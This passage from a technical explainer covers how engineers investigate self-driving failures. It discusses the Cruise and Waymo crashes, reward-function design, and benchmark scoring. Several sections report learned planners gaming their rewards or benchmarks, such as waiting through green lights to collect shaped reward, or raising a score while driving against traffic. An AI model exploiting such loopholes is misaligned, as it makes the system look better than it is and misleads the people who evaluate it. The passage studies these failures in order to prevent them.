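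In one of their cases, an open-source system called LAV stops in a roundabout because of a red truck ahead. A learned model estimates the probability that the car should brake, and the car brakes whenever this estimate exceeds a hand-set threshold of 0.1. The truck looks a little like a red traffic light, which raises the estimate to about 0.2. The car drives on if either the truck is removed or the threshold is raised, but raising the speed setting changes nothing.

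Feng and colleagues tried the tool on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types and found a responsible setting for 10 of the types. The other two types occurred because the software lacked features, such as a way to avoid being hit from the side while the car is standing still. Without narrowing the search to one module, the tool found nothing in 12 hours.

One of the ten successes shows a weakness of the but-for test, which is that many changes would prevent a given failure, including some that nobody should make. LAV had stopped for the wrong traffic light because its learned model misread the light. The tool prevented the stop by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which was easy to change but was not the source of the error. At that setting, the car may also drive through real red lights whenever the model is less than 90% sure. Feng and colleagues checked their changes on 200 further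 runs, but these were slight variations of the original ones and might not reveal the danger.

Two successors from 2026 use language models to reason from the record, without reruns. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, whose agents suggest which module is faulty and then test that suggestion against the recording. For instance, they check whether the module's output made sense given its inputs, which helps to distinguish a module that made an error from one that only passed it on. HINT then compares the module's design documents with its code. On real Apollo bugs, it placed the faulty class (a unit of code) among its top five candidates 77.8% of the time.

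One bug that Zheng and colleagues describe shows why this is useful. Apollo did not overtake a car that was almost stationary. The fault was in the prediction module, which has more than 29,000 lines of code. A filter there was discarding valid paths for nearby vehicles, which made the planner look overcautious.

In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) tested a workflow on 12 past incidents from Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Several agents investigate each incident separately, using different methods. Only one sees the theory of whoever reported the incident, so a wrong theory cannot mislead the others. The workflow ranked the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 of the 12 cases. A single agent did so in 8, at about a ninth of the cost ($0.94 per incident against $8.69).

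Two human experts then compared the workflow's explanations with the known fix. One accepted a top-three explanation in nine cases and the other in four. If experts who can see the fix disagree this much, a high score for finding the faulty file is weak evidence that a tool has explained the failure. The explanations also remain untested until somebody changes the suspected code and reruns the incident, and a learned module may have no faulty line to find.

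### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed 5th Street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. She had passed through the lane of a driverless Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next lane when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

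Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published the analysis, with large parts blacked out, in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that the data were complete.

| Seconds from impact | Event | Robotaxi's response |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Woman enters the crosswalk | Predicts that she will cross its lane, keeps accelerating |
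| −2.9 | Nissan hits her | Holds its speed of 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead | None, at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | | Sends braking and steering commands, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops | |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi moves off, dragging her | Pulls over, at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | | Registers a mismatch in wheel speeds, begins to stop |
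| 8.8 | Robotaxi comes to rest | |

Exponent analysed the impact and the later movement separately. That was the right decision, because the system made different errors in each.

Before the impact, the software tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either path would cross the self-driving car's path, not whether the two might hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software recognised her only intermittently. It eventually braked because it detected something in the road ahead.

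Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided contact if it had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a critique by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that the car had time to stop once the pedestrian was in its lane. But she landed there 0.78 seconds before impact, so that is true only if the car needed no time to detect her and plan a response.

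A better case against the software starts with the Nissan's collision, which came 2.1 seconds before the deadline, a long time for a computer. Exponent wrote that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to that collision, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation.

Exponent also judged that a reasonable human would probably have hit her. It allowed a driver 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, and apparently compared the total with the 2.9 seconds available. This comparison overstates the time a driver needs, apparently for the same reason as NTSB's estimate for Tempe. By Exponent's deadline, a driver who responded within 2.1 seconds would have stopped in time. That is near the fast end of Exponent's range, so many attentive drivers would still have hit her, though at a lower speed.

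Earlier braking would have reduced the impact speed even if it came too late to prevent contact. Exponent did not calculate by how much. A rough estimate can assume braking at 7 metres per second squared after a lag of 0.2 seconds, which roughly reproduces Exponent's 0.78-second deadline for avoiding contact. A command half a second before impact would then have cut the impact speed from 18.6 to about 13 mph and the impact energy by about half.

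The law firm that reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators wrote that the accident "would never have occurred but for a human hit-and-run driver". Koopman calls a similar statement narrowly true. The but-for test allows several causes at once, so the hit-and-run driver being one cause does not rule out the robotaxi as another. Koopman also objects that the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its learned model predicted she would be gone in time. Speeding up may well have mattered, since a slower car would have been further back when she landed.

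After the impact, the software had to decide whether to keep the car where it was or move it out of traffic. This depended partly on where the collision had occurred, which the software inferred from the last tracked position of the object it had hit. The woman was so close that the relevant lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, and the resulting track put her beside the car. The software therefore registered a side impact, which required it to stop in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

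The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but it moved because the edge of that lane was wrongly labelled on its map. On Exponent's account, correcting either error alone would probably have kept the car still, because a frontal impact did not call for a pullover and an accurate map would have shown that the pullover was complete. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, although the but-for test gives no basis for that ranking.

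Exponent also found that the software's failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian did not affect the pullover, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. Identifying her position correctly, however, would have changed what the car did.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) mentions the side-impact error but neither the map nor the late braking. It estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise updated only the collision detection software, and said that with the update the car "would have remained stationary". It did not describe the test behind this statement. The official form, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for not reported.

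### A child in Santa Monica and a modelled driver

Developers often ask what a human driver would have done in the same situation, instead of testing a change to one part of the software. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a tall SUV. She suffered minor injuries.

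According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the robotaxi detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company added that its "peer-reviewed model" predicts a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the energy it has at 6 mph.

Waymo's post neither names the model nor lists its assumptions. The result must depend on how fast the human was driving, when the girl became visible, how long the human took to react and how hard they braked. Waymo specified "this same situation", which suggests that the modelled human was also doing 17 mph. If the human and the robotaxi braked equally hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the two impact speeds imply a difference in reaction time of

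$$\Delta t = \frac{6.26^2 - 2.68^2}{2 \times 7 \times 7.6} \approx 0.3 \text{ seconds}$$

where 6.26, 2.68 and 7.6 metres per second are 14, 6 and 17 mph. It is quite plausible that a computer reacts 0.3 seconds faster than an attentive person, so Waymo's figures are believable as an answer to the question it asked.

However, a careful driver might have been driving slower than 17 mph there. On the same assumptions, a human with the slower reaction time, approaching at about 12 mph, would have stopped just short of her. Comparing the two drivers at the same speed therefore cannot show whether that speed was itself a fault.

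NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) addresses that choice. It opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The investigation also covers posted speed limits and what the car did after the impact.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds. NTSB does not give the robotaxi's speed in the 15 mph zone, so it is unclear whether the car broke that limit. NTSB released these preliminary findings on 3 March 2026, when it was still investigating every aspect of the crash and had not determined a probable cause.

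### When there is no stage to replace

An end-to-end system may have no object list or predicted path for engineers to overwrite. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that, on such a system, their tool can find the road user that triggered a crash but not the part of the software at fault.

Engineers can still change the scene to test what the car was reacting to. Many planners use attention, a mechanism that gives each input a weight. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) tests whether these weights show which objects affect the driving of a planner called PlanT 2.0, by removing one object at a time from a simulated scene and measuring how the driving changes. It concludes that weight and relevance are not the same, so a large weight on a cyclist does not prove that the car was reacting to the cyclist. Removing single objects can also mislead, because if two stopped cars block the road, each will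 look irrelevant while the other is still there.

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. A small extra model called a probe can often read a prediction from a network's internal activity, even when the network never outputs one. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes on three learned driving models. The researchers altered the internal activity, either to make another vehicle appear to be heading into the car's path or to correct a wrong prediction, and checked whether the plan changed. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for one model, 37 of 58 for another and 40 of 64 for the third.

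This experiment comes closest to replacing a stage's output, and it suggests that these models use their predictions. But in more than a third of cases the plan did not change, so a wrong internal prediction does not by itself explain a bad plan. The researchers also used a probe to read the plan. In addition, an artificial edit may put the network into a state it would never reach on the road.

Attribution maps, which mark the parts of the camera images that most influenced the planned path, provide weaker evidence. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) derives three measures from such maps to detect when a planner relies too heavily on a few parts of the image. Across three end-to-end planners, the measures separated plans that would lead to a collision from those that would not with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers calculated that score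 on the same data they used to fit the measures, which tends to inflate it. Even a perfect score would show only that over-reliance and collisions are correlated, not that over-reliance caused a particular collision.

Some researchers ask a language model for the cause of a failure. *CorrectAD* (2025) gives a model the video from six cameras and the planned path, and asks whether the foreground, the background or the weather made the planner crash. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model that a video shows an accident or hazard, then asks for the cause and for a what-if question with its answer. These answers may help sort thousands of failures into groups, but the model doesn't see the planner's internal computation, so a plausible explanation of a crash may not match what happened inside the planner.

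Some driving models put their reasoning into words, and *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests whether that reasoning matches how they drive. In one task, the car is going straight at 5.86 metres per second, and the model must say whether it could have kept going without steering if a parked truck had drifted half a lane towards the car. It must also give the path it would have taken over the next 1.5 seconds. If the model answers "no" but gives a straight path, its stated reasoning does not describe its driving.

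Agreement between a model's explanation and its path proves less than disagreement, because the model could produce a sensible version of both from the same images without the explanation affecting the path. To test for this, engineers could treat the written reasoning as a stage and change it while keeping the images the same. For example, they could insert a sentence saying that the truck is drifting into the lane, then rerun the model. If the path stays the same, that part of the reasoning was not affecting it.

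## Checking the reward or cost function

Sometimes a replay shows that the car detected the pedestrian and predicted her path correctly but still drove on. The investigator then needs to check the rule that scored the planner's options. A hand-written planner uses a cost function that runs in the car, while engineers use a reward function to train a learned planner and normally leave it out of the car. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the same checks work for both. However, a corrected cost function changes the driving as soon as the car receives the software update, while a corrected reward function has no effect until engineers retrain the model.

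### Turning several goals into one number

A driving reward has to add up things that have no common unit. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the usual terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. A simple reward for time step $t$ is

$$r_t = w_p\,p_t - w_d\,d_t - w_v\,v_t - w_c\,c_t$$

where $p_t$ is progress along the route, $d_t$ is discomfort such as hard braking, $v_t$ counts broken traffic rules, and $c_t$ is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. Engineers choose the weights $w$, and each ratio between two weights is an exchange rate. If a crash costs 100 points and a kilometre earns 1, a crash is worth 100 kilometres.

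Published reward weights can imply odd trade-offs. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a simulated car gets 25 points for finishing its trip. It loses 10 for hitting another vehicle, and 15 for either hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. Because the last two penalties are equal, the final scores alone give the car no reason to swerve onto an empty verge to avoid a cyclist.

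The reward in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) subtracts 500 points for a collision. It also subtracts points at every step for any difference between the car's speed and a target of 5, so a stationary car loses at least 5 points per step. If each step lasts 0.05 seconds, like the simulator's own time step, a car that waits five seconds for someone to cross loses at least as many points as it would for a collision. A collision also ends the episode, which stops further losses, though standing still for too long ends it as well.

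Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a fixed collision penalty treats a low-speed bump the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers therefore make the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed.

The exact weights do not always matter much. In *Driving is a Game* (2025), changing them had only a minor effect on a planner's benchmark results, while removing whole terms, especially the progress term, made the results noticeably worse. This finding covers only one planner and one range of weights, but it suggests that an investigator should look for missing terms before examining the exact weights.

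### The crash rate implied by the weights

Take a reward of 1 point per kilometre, minus 100 per crash, and 0 for staying parked. If a car crashes once every $D$ kilometres on average, its expected reward per kilometre is

$$1 - \frac{100}{D}$$

This is positive whenever $D$ is more than 100. A car that crashes every 200 kilometres earns half a point per kilometre, so under this reward it should drive rather than stay parked.

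Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, call the break-even rate an indifference point and compare it with human crash rates. In data from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, US drivers aged 16 and 17 have roughly one police-reported crash per 110,000 kilometres. They estimate that being drunk multiplies the risk by 37, which gives about one crash per 3,000 kilometres. A car could therefore crash 30 times as often as a drunk teenager and still break even under the example reward.

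Raising the crash penalty to fix this can teach the model to stay parked. The penalty would have to be about 110,000 points to require the safety of a sober 16-year-old, and a model drives terribly at the start of training. If it crashes once per kilometre, driving earns about minus 110,000 points per kilometre and parking still earns 0, so training will push the model towards parking. A parked car gets no practice, so the model may never learn the careful driving that would score above zero. And if it can't learn to drive that safely, parking is the best behaviour available to it.

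*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) reports a planner trained on safety terms alone. It scored 98.6 out of 100 for avoiding collisions but made little progress, and adding a progress term raised its overall score substantially, to 82.4. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier system whose reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road. If other traffic reacted to the car, never moving would be optimal under that reward. The system learned to drive anyway, partly because its designers also trained it to imitate people, and partly because the simulator replayed recorded traffic, which would run into a stationary car.

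Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, or starting from a model that already drives fairly well. Either should help with the learning problem, but engineers would still have to work out the true value some other way.

### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues turned their concerns into eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the authors, and could calculate trip scores for nine.

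| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving as well as for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Order of preference | The reward ranks two trips differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The break-even crash rate is too high | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
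| Loopholes | The trained model repeats bad behaviour that earns reward | One example, a racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing goals | An outcome that people care about has no term | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Engineers tuned the weights until training worked | 8 of 8 papers whose authors described their process |
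| Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward, discount, time step or ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

They treat a failure on shaping, preference, risk tolerance or loopholes as a flaw in the reward, and the others as warnings.

The preference check is the easiest to run. It compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through a trip with one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. A reward function wrongly scores the crash higher when the points for half a trip exceed the crash penalty, or when the penalty for standing still is larger than the penalty for crashing.

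The two rewards that passed the preference check still failed on risk. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, or about once every 1.5 kilometres, would count as acceptable. These were research systems, and one of the nine drove in a racing video game, where a crash matters less. Companies seldom publish their rewards, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a deployed system would do better.

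Trial and error probably explains a lot of this. If engineers adjust the reward's weights until a model learns to drive, those weights reflect what made training work, and nobody has decided how much risk is acceptable. Tuning also fits the reward to one algorithm. Knox and colleagues suspect that it also fits the reward to training runs shorter than the final one.

Writing the missing terms is hard. Suppose the progress term rewards the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest in advance, though most passengers would much prefer the second taxi. Knox and colleagues propose measuring everything in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Designers still have to choose how much risk to accept, but using money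 makes that choice visible. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 and nothing else counts, the break-even point is one death per 11.6 million kilometres, and people can argue about whether that is good enough.

### How shaping changes which behaviour is best

Useful feedback is rare in driving, because a trip may last half an hour before the car arrives or crashes. Engineers therefore add small rewards for behaviour they expect to help, such as staying near the middle of the lane. This practice, called reward shaping, can speed up learning but can also change which behaviour earns the most reward.

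Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist. The chance of a crash is 0.2% if the car stays in its lane and 0.02% if it changes lanes. With a penalty of 100 points per crash, the expected penalty is 0.2 points for staying and 0.02 for changing lanes, so the car should change lanes. An engineer who dislikes weaving then adds a penalty of 0.5 points for each lane change. This raises the expected penalty for changing lanes to 0.52 points, so the best behaviour under the new reward is to stay in the lane and pass close to the cyclist, at ten times the risk of a crash. One of the papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed did penalise lane changes.

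There is a safe way to shape. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged if they take the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after a step, $\gamma$ is the discount from the training formula, and $\Phi$ is any function that rates situations. If $\gamma$ is 1, the extra rewards over a trip add up to $\Phi$ at the end minus $\Phi$ at the start, and everything in between cancels. A car that drives in a circle gains nothing, because it ends where it began. If $\Phi$ also has the same value at the end of every trip, shaping adds the same constant to every possible way of driving and can't change their order. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used shaping, and none of the eight offered this guarantee or a similar one.

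Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, a well-known driving model, in the CARLA simulator with its original reward, which rewards the car at every step for having the right speed, position and direction. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a waiting car earns the full reward for speed. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and the car sometimes learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one. In many training runs the car eventually stopped doing this, but the finished model still slowed down on its way to green lights, presumably to catch the next red.

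They then changed the mini-batch size, the number of examples that training averages over before each update. They measured results by driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

| Reward | Driving score, batches of 256 | Driving score, batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's shaped reward | 34 | 2 |
| Simple route reward | 21 | 38 |

Larger batches normally let engineers train on more data, but with the shaped reward, the model got stuck on many routes without driving, because a stationary car still earned points for its position and direction. Driving properly would have earned more, but the model didn't learn to do so. This differs from a reward that is highest for dangerous driving. By the test of perfect learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the fault was in the learning procedure, although changing the reward fixed it.

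The replacement pays only for progress along the route:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ is 1 unless the car breaks a softer rule, such as a speed limit, in which case the factor reduces the points for progress. A serious infraction ends the episode, and $T$ is a final penalty of 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for anything else. The car earns points only for progress, up to 100 per route, so waiting earns nothing. With 300 million training samples, the model reached a driving score of 64.

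This reward closes the green-light loophole but still fails the check with the parked car. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 points and loses 1, while a parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that the model would not learn early in training to avoid driving. That works in a simulator, where the 64-point model hit pedestrians at a rate of 0.01, against 0.45 for the original Roach (which had far less training data). But the reward is not a measure of how much crashing is acceptable.

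### Training on a benchmark score

Suppose a score equals the true quality of a plan plus some error. If ten plans are about equally good, the plan with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favour. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, so it can turn a small error in the score into a habit. Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A score can therefore work well for comparing models that nobody trained on it, but much less well once a model has been trained on it.

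Benchmarks have now become targets. NAVSIM, a popular test built on recorded driving, scores a four-second plan as

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a stationary object, and 0 if it causes a worse collision. $DAC$ is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 otherwise. The terms in the fraction are progress, time to collision and comfort. Because the score is a product, progress can't make up for a zero, as it could if the terms were added. But a plan that hits a lamp post can still keep half its score.

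The benchmark measures whether a car drives in the correct direction, but this formula gives that measurement a weight of zero. For *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of plans that matched on the scored terms, but one plan in each pair drove against traffic for an average of 8.8 metres. The scores within each pair differed by about 0.00002 on average.

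They then compared published models before and after each was trained or redesigned to improve the score. Direction and lane keeping are scored from 0 to 1, and jitter measures how much a planned path wiggles.

| Model | Score | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 to 0.905 | 0.980 to 0.967 | 0.860 to 0.802 | 0.50 to 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 to 0.903 | 0.980 to 0.974 | 0.857 to 0.832 | 0.64 to 1.56 |
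| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 to 0.905 | 0.987 to 0.985 | 0.863 to 0.851 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 to 0.909 | 0.981 to 0.968 | 0.860 to 0.840 | 0.62 to 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 to 0.846 | 0.946 to 0.963 | 0.813 to 0.827 | 0.99 to 0.78 |

Four models scored higher but got worse at things the score doesn't measure, although Qwen-Drive's change in direction was too small to be statistically significant. DiffusionDrive's figures come from comparing two released versions, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

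A missing term allows bad behaviour but does not always lead to it. NoRD improved on every measure in the table. It started from a much lower score, so it had plenty of room to raise that score by driving better. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, which presumably limits how strange its plans can get.

The jitter went unnoticed because the benchmark scores the motion of a simulated car, not the plan itself. A tracking controller drives a simple model of a car along the plan, and the benchmark scores the result. In ReCogDrive-2B, reinforcement learning raised the average peak acceleration in the plans from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the peak in the simulated car's forward motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. The comfort score didn't reveal the jitter either, because it is pass/fail and only 0.14% of plans failed.

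Multiplication also makes the score change abruptly. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) drew six plans per scene from the same model and found that in 153 of 12,146 scenes, the scores differed by at least 50 points out of 100. Picking the best plan in every scene would have added 1.16 points on average, and 143 scenes accounted for about two-fifths of that gain. The four published models it lists are only 1.3 points apart, so a few near misses can decide a ranking.

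Even so, the benchmark still has some use. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared NAVSIM scores with driving scores from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, and found a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. One method, SafeDrive, fell from third to fifth because of how it traded safety against progress.

### Gains that depend on the simulator

Zhu and colleagues also tested the models in a closed-loop simulator, on 288 scenes from a set chosen for difficulty. The models made a new plan every half second for four seconds. In one version, a tracking controller followed each plan, much as in the benchmark. In the other, which they call playback, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned.

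Reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's average score by 0.136 with the controller but lowered it by 0.388 with playback. The number of times it left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller and rose from 26 to 111 with playback. Both ReCogDrive models also improved with the controller and got worse with playback, while NoRD improved with both.

Comparing successive plans shows part of what went wrong. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the trained Qwen-Drive's plans predicted that the car would slow down. But the next plan, half a second later, usually gave a higher speed for the same moment, by about 2.2 metres per second on average. If each new plan delays the braking, the car never brakes. With the controller in place, the average upward revision was only about 0.6 metres per second.

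Real cars have inertia and a controller, so the tracking version is probably closer to real driving, and the experiment doesn't show that these models would drive off real streets. But it shows that some of the improvement depended on the combination of model and controller. Replacing the controller could therefore expose a fault that reinforcement learning introduced into the model months earlier.

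Some benchmarks contain ordinary bugs. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mixed up degrees and radians and assumed half the simulator's real sampling rate, so almost any movement counted as uncomfortable. The score also counted every second, so a stuck car kept adding comfortable seconds to its score. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97. Fixing the calculations reduced it to 0.66, and scoring comfort by distance travelled reduced it to 0.06.

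The eight models had not been trained on the comfort score, so nobody is known to have exploited this loophole. It would have been easy to exploit, since the two models with the highest comfort scores had the lowest driving scores.

A second bug in Bench2Drive causes more trouble for investigators. Its default controller often replaced a model's steering with its own, aimed at the next point on the route. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues disabled this override on a ten-route subset, the UniAD model's driving score fell from 53 to 20, while VAD's stayed at 52. Under the default settings, a car that ignored its sensors and followed the route at constant speed scored 49. UniAD's original score was therefore partly due to the test software's steering.

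*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that training in a learned simulator, where a neural network predicts how traffic will respond, can exploit the network's mistakes and produce actions that look best in the simulator but fail outside it. An investigator can test for this by rerunning the behaviour in a different simulator, or with a different controller, and checking whether the advantage remains.

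### Closing the loopholes

Some developers now look for loopholes before training. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a score that compares its path with up to three paths rated by people. They found two loopholes. The score checks the path only at three and five seconds, so the car could stray in between. It also counts only the best match, so the model could learn to copy whichever rated path was easiest. For training, they checked the path at every second from one to five and blended the three comparisons, using weights that the model could not influence.

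The standard score rose from about 7.7 to 8.2 on 100 driving sequences held out of this training. It rose by 1.26, more than twice as much, across all 438 sequences, most of which the model had trained on. So part of the gain did not carry over to new scenes, even with both loopholes closed. The method also changed how the model explores different manoeuvres, so the improvement can't be credited to the new reward alone.

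It also helps to measure something the reward leaves out. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) trains simulated road users whose behaviour engineers can adjust. An early version scored high on its speed reward because most of the simulated drivers stalled. The researchers caught this by tracking how many drivers had stopped and comparing the drivers' average speed with that of recorded traffic. Either of these simple measures would also have exposed the car waiting at green lights.

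Other remedies keep the model close to human driving or replace the hand-written formula:

- *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives plus or minus one point for each traffic rule that applies, averages them, and subtracts a penalty for departing from what an expert did. The penalty should rule out bizarre solutions. But the average treats every applicable rule as equally important, and the expert may have made a mistake.
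- *DriveReward* (2026) trains a separate model to judge driving and uses its judgement as the reward. This raised a driving model's Bench2Drive score from 40.2 to 51.4. Like Waymo's Critic, the judge is a learned model and may have blind spots of its own.
- *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) varies the weights at random during training and tells the model which weights apply. One model then learns many styles of driving. Somebody still has to choose the weights for the real car, although they can now try several without retraining.

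The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls reward design, together with how models explore, a central open problem. That seems right, because each of these fixes either deals with loopholes that somebody had already thought of or moves the judgement somewhere else.

### A utility pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo robotaxi without passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software and map on all 672 of its vehicles that could drive without a human. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo filled in, such a collision could happen only if four things were true:

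1. the pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface;
2. perception gave the pole a low damage score;
3. the pole was in the car's intended path;
4. nothing else near the pole would make the car steer clear.

The filing does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs something like this to treat a paper bag differently from a concrete block. If that reading is correct, perception sets the score separately for each object, and the score acts as a weight in the cost function. The planner could then have minimised the cost function correctly and still chosen a path into a pole, because the pole's damage score was as low as a paper bag's.

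All four conditions had to hold, so each passes the but-for test, but the test doesn't show where the fault began. The perception system may have been trained on too few examples of poles standing in the road, or the cost function may be at fault because it allows contact with a solid object based on one estimate. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the pole's score at each moment and the lowest score that would have changed the car's path. The field for the cause contains only "NR", as in Cruise's recall report.

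Waymo added hard road edges to the map near poles, which removes the first condition wherever the map is right. It also updated the software to respond better to poles and similar permanent objects. The filing does not specify whether the update corrected the score or made the planner rely on it less. This matters because a better score for poles may not improve the software's response to other unusual objects, such as a bollard or a steel cable.

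### A rolling stop by design

In January 2022, Tesla recalled cars over a function that worked as designed. The function, called "rolling stop", was part of FSD Beta, the company's driver-assistance system at the time. It let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla gave the design itself as the cause and listed seven conditions for using the function. The driver had to enable it in the settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at below 5.6 mph. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists, and have a good view. Every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

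Someone at Tesla had evidently weighed time and smoothness against the law and the risk, and had carefully specified the result. According to The Drive, most US states require a full stop at a stop sign. More data or longer training would not have helped, and the software would have passed a test of whether it met its specification.

The risk was probably small when the conditions really held. At 5.6 mph, or 2.5 metres per second, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 45 centimetres once the brakes act. But two of the conditions depend on the car detecting every relevant road user. A full stop gives the perception system more time to detect a cyclist it has missed, and the function removed that time when the software had detected nobody.

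Tesla introduced the rolling-stop function in October 2020. The company discussed it with NHTSA twice in January 2022, decided on a recall the day after the second meeting, and disabled the function in 53,822 cars with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it.

In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. Fortune (2023) reported that examples of their unsafe behaviour at junctions again included failing to stop completely. If the 2022 update had worked as described, it had already removed the hand-written rule permitting rolling stops, so the behaviour needed another explanation. One possibility is that the system learned it by imitating human drivers, many of whom also roll through stop signs.

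## Checking for conflicts between goals

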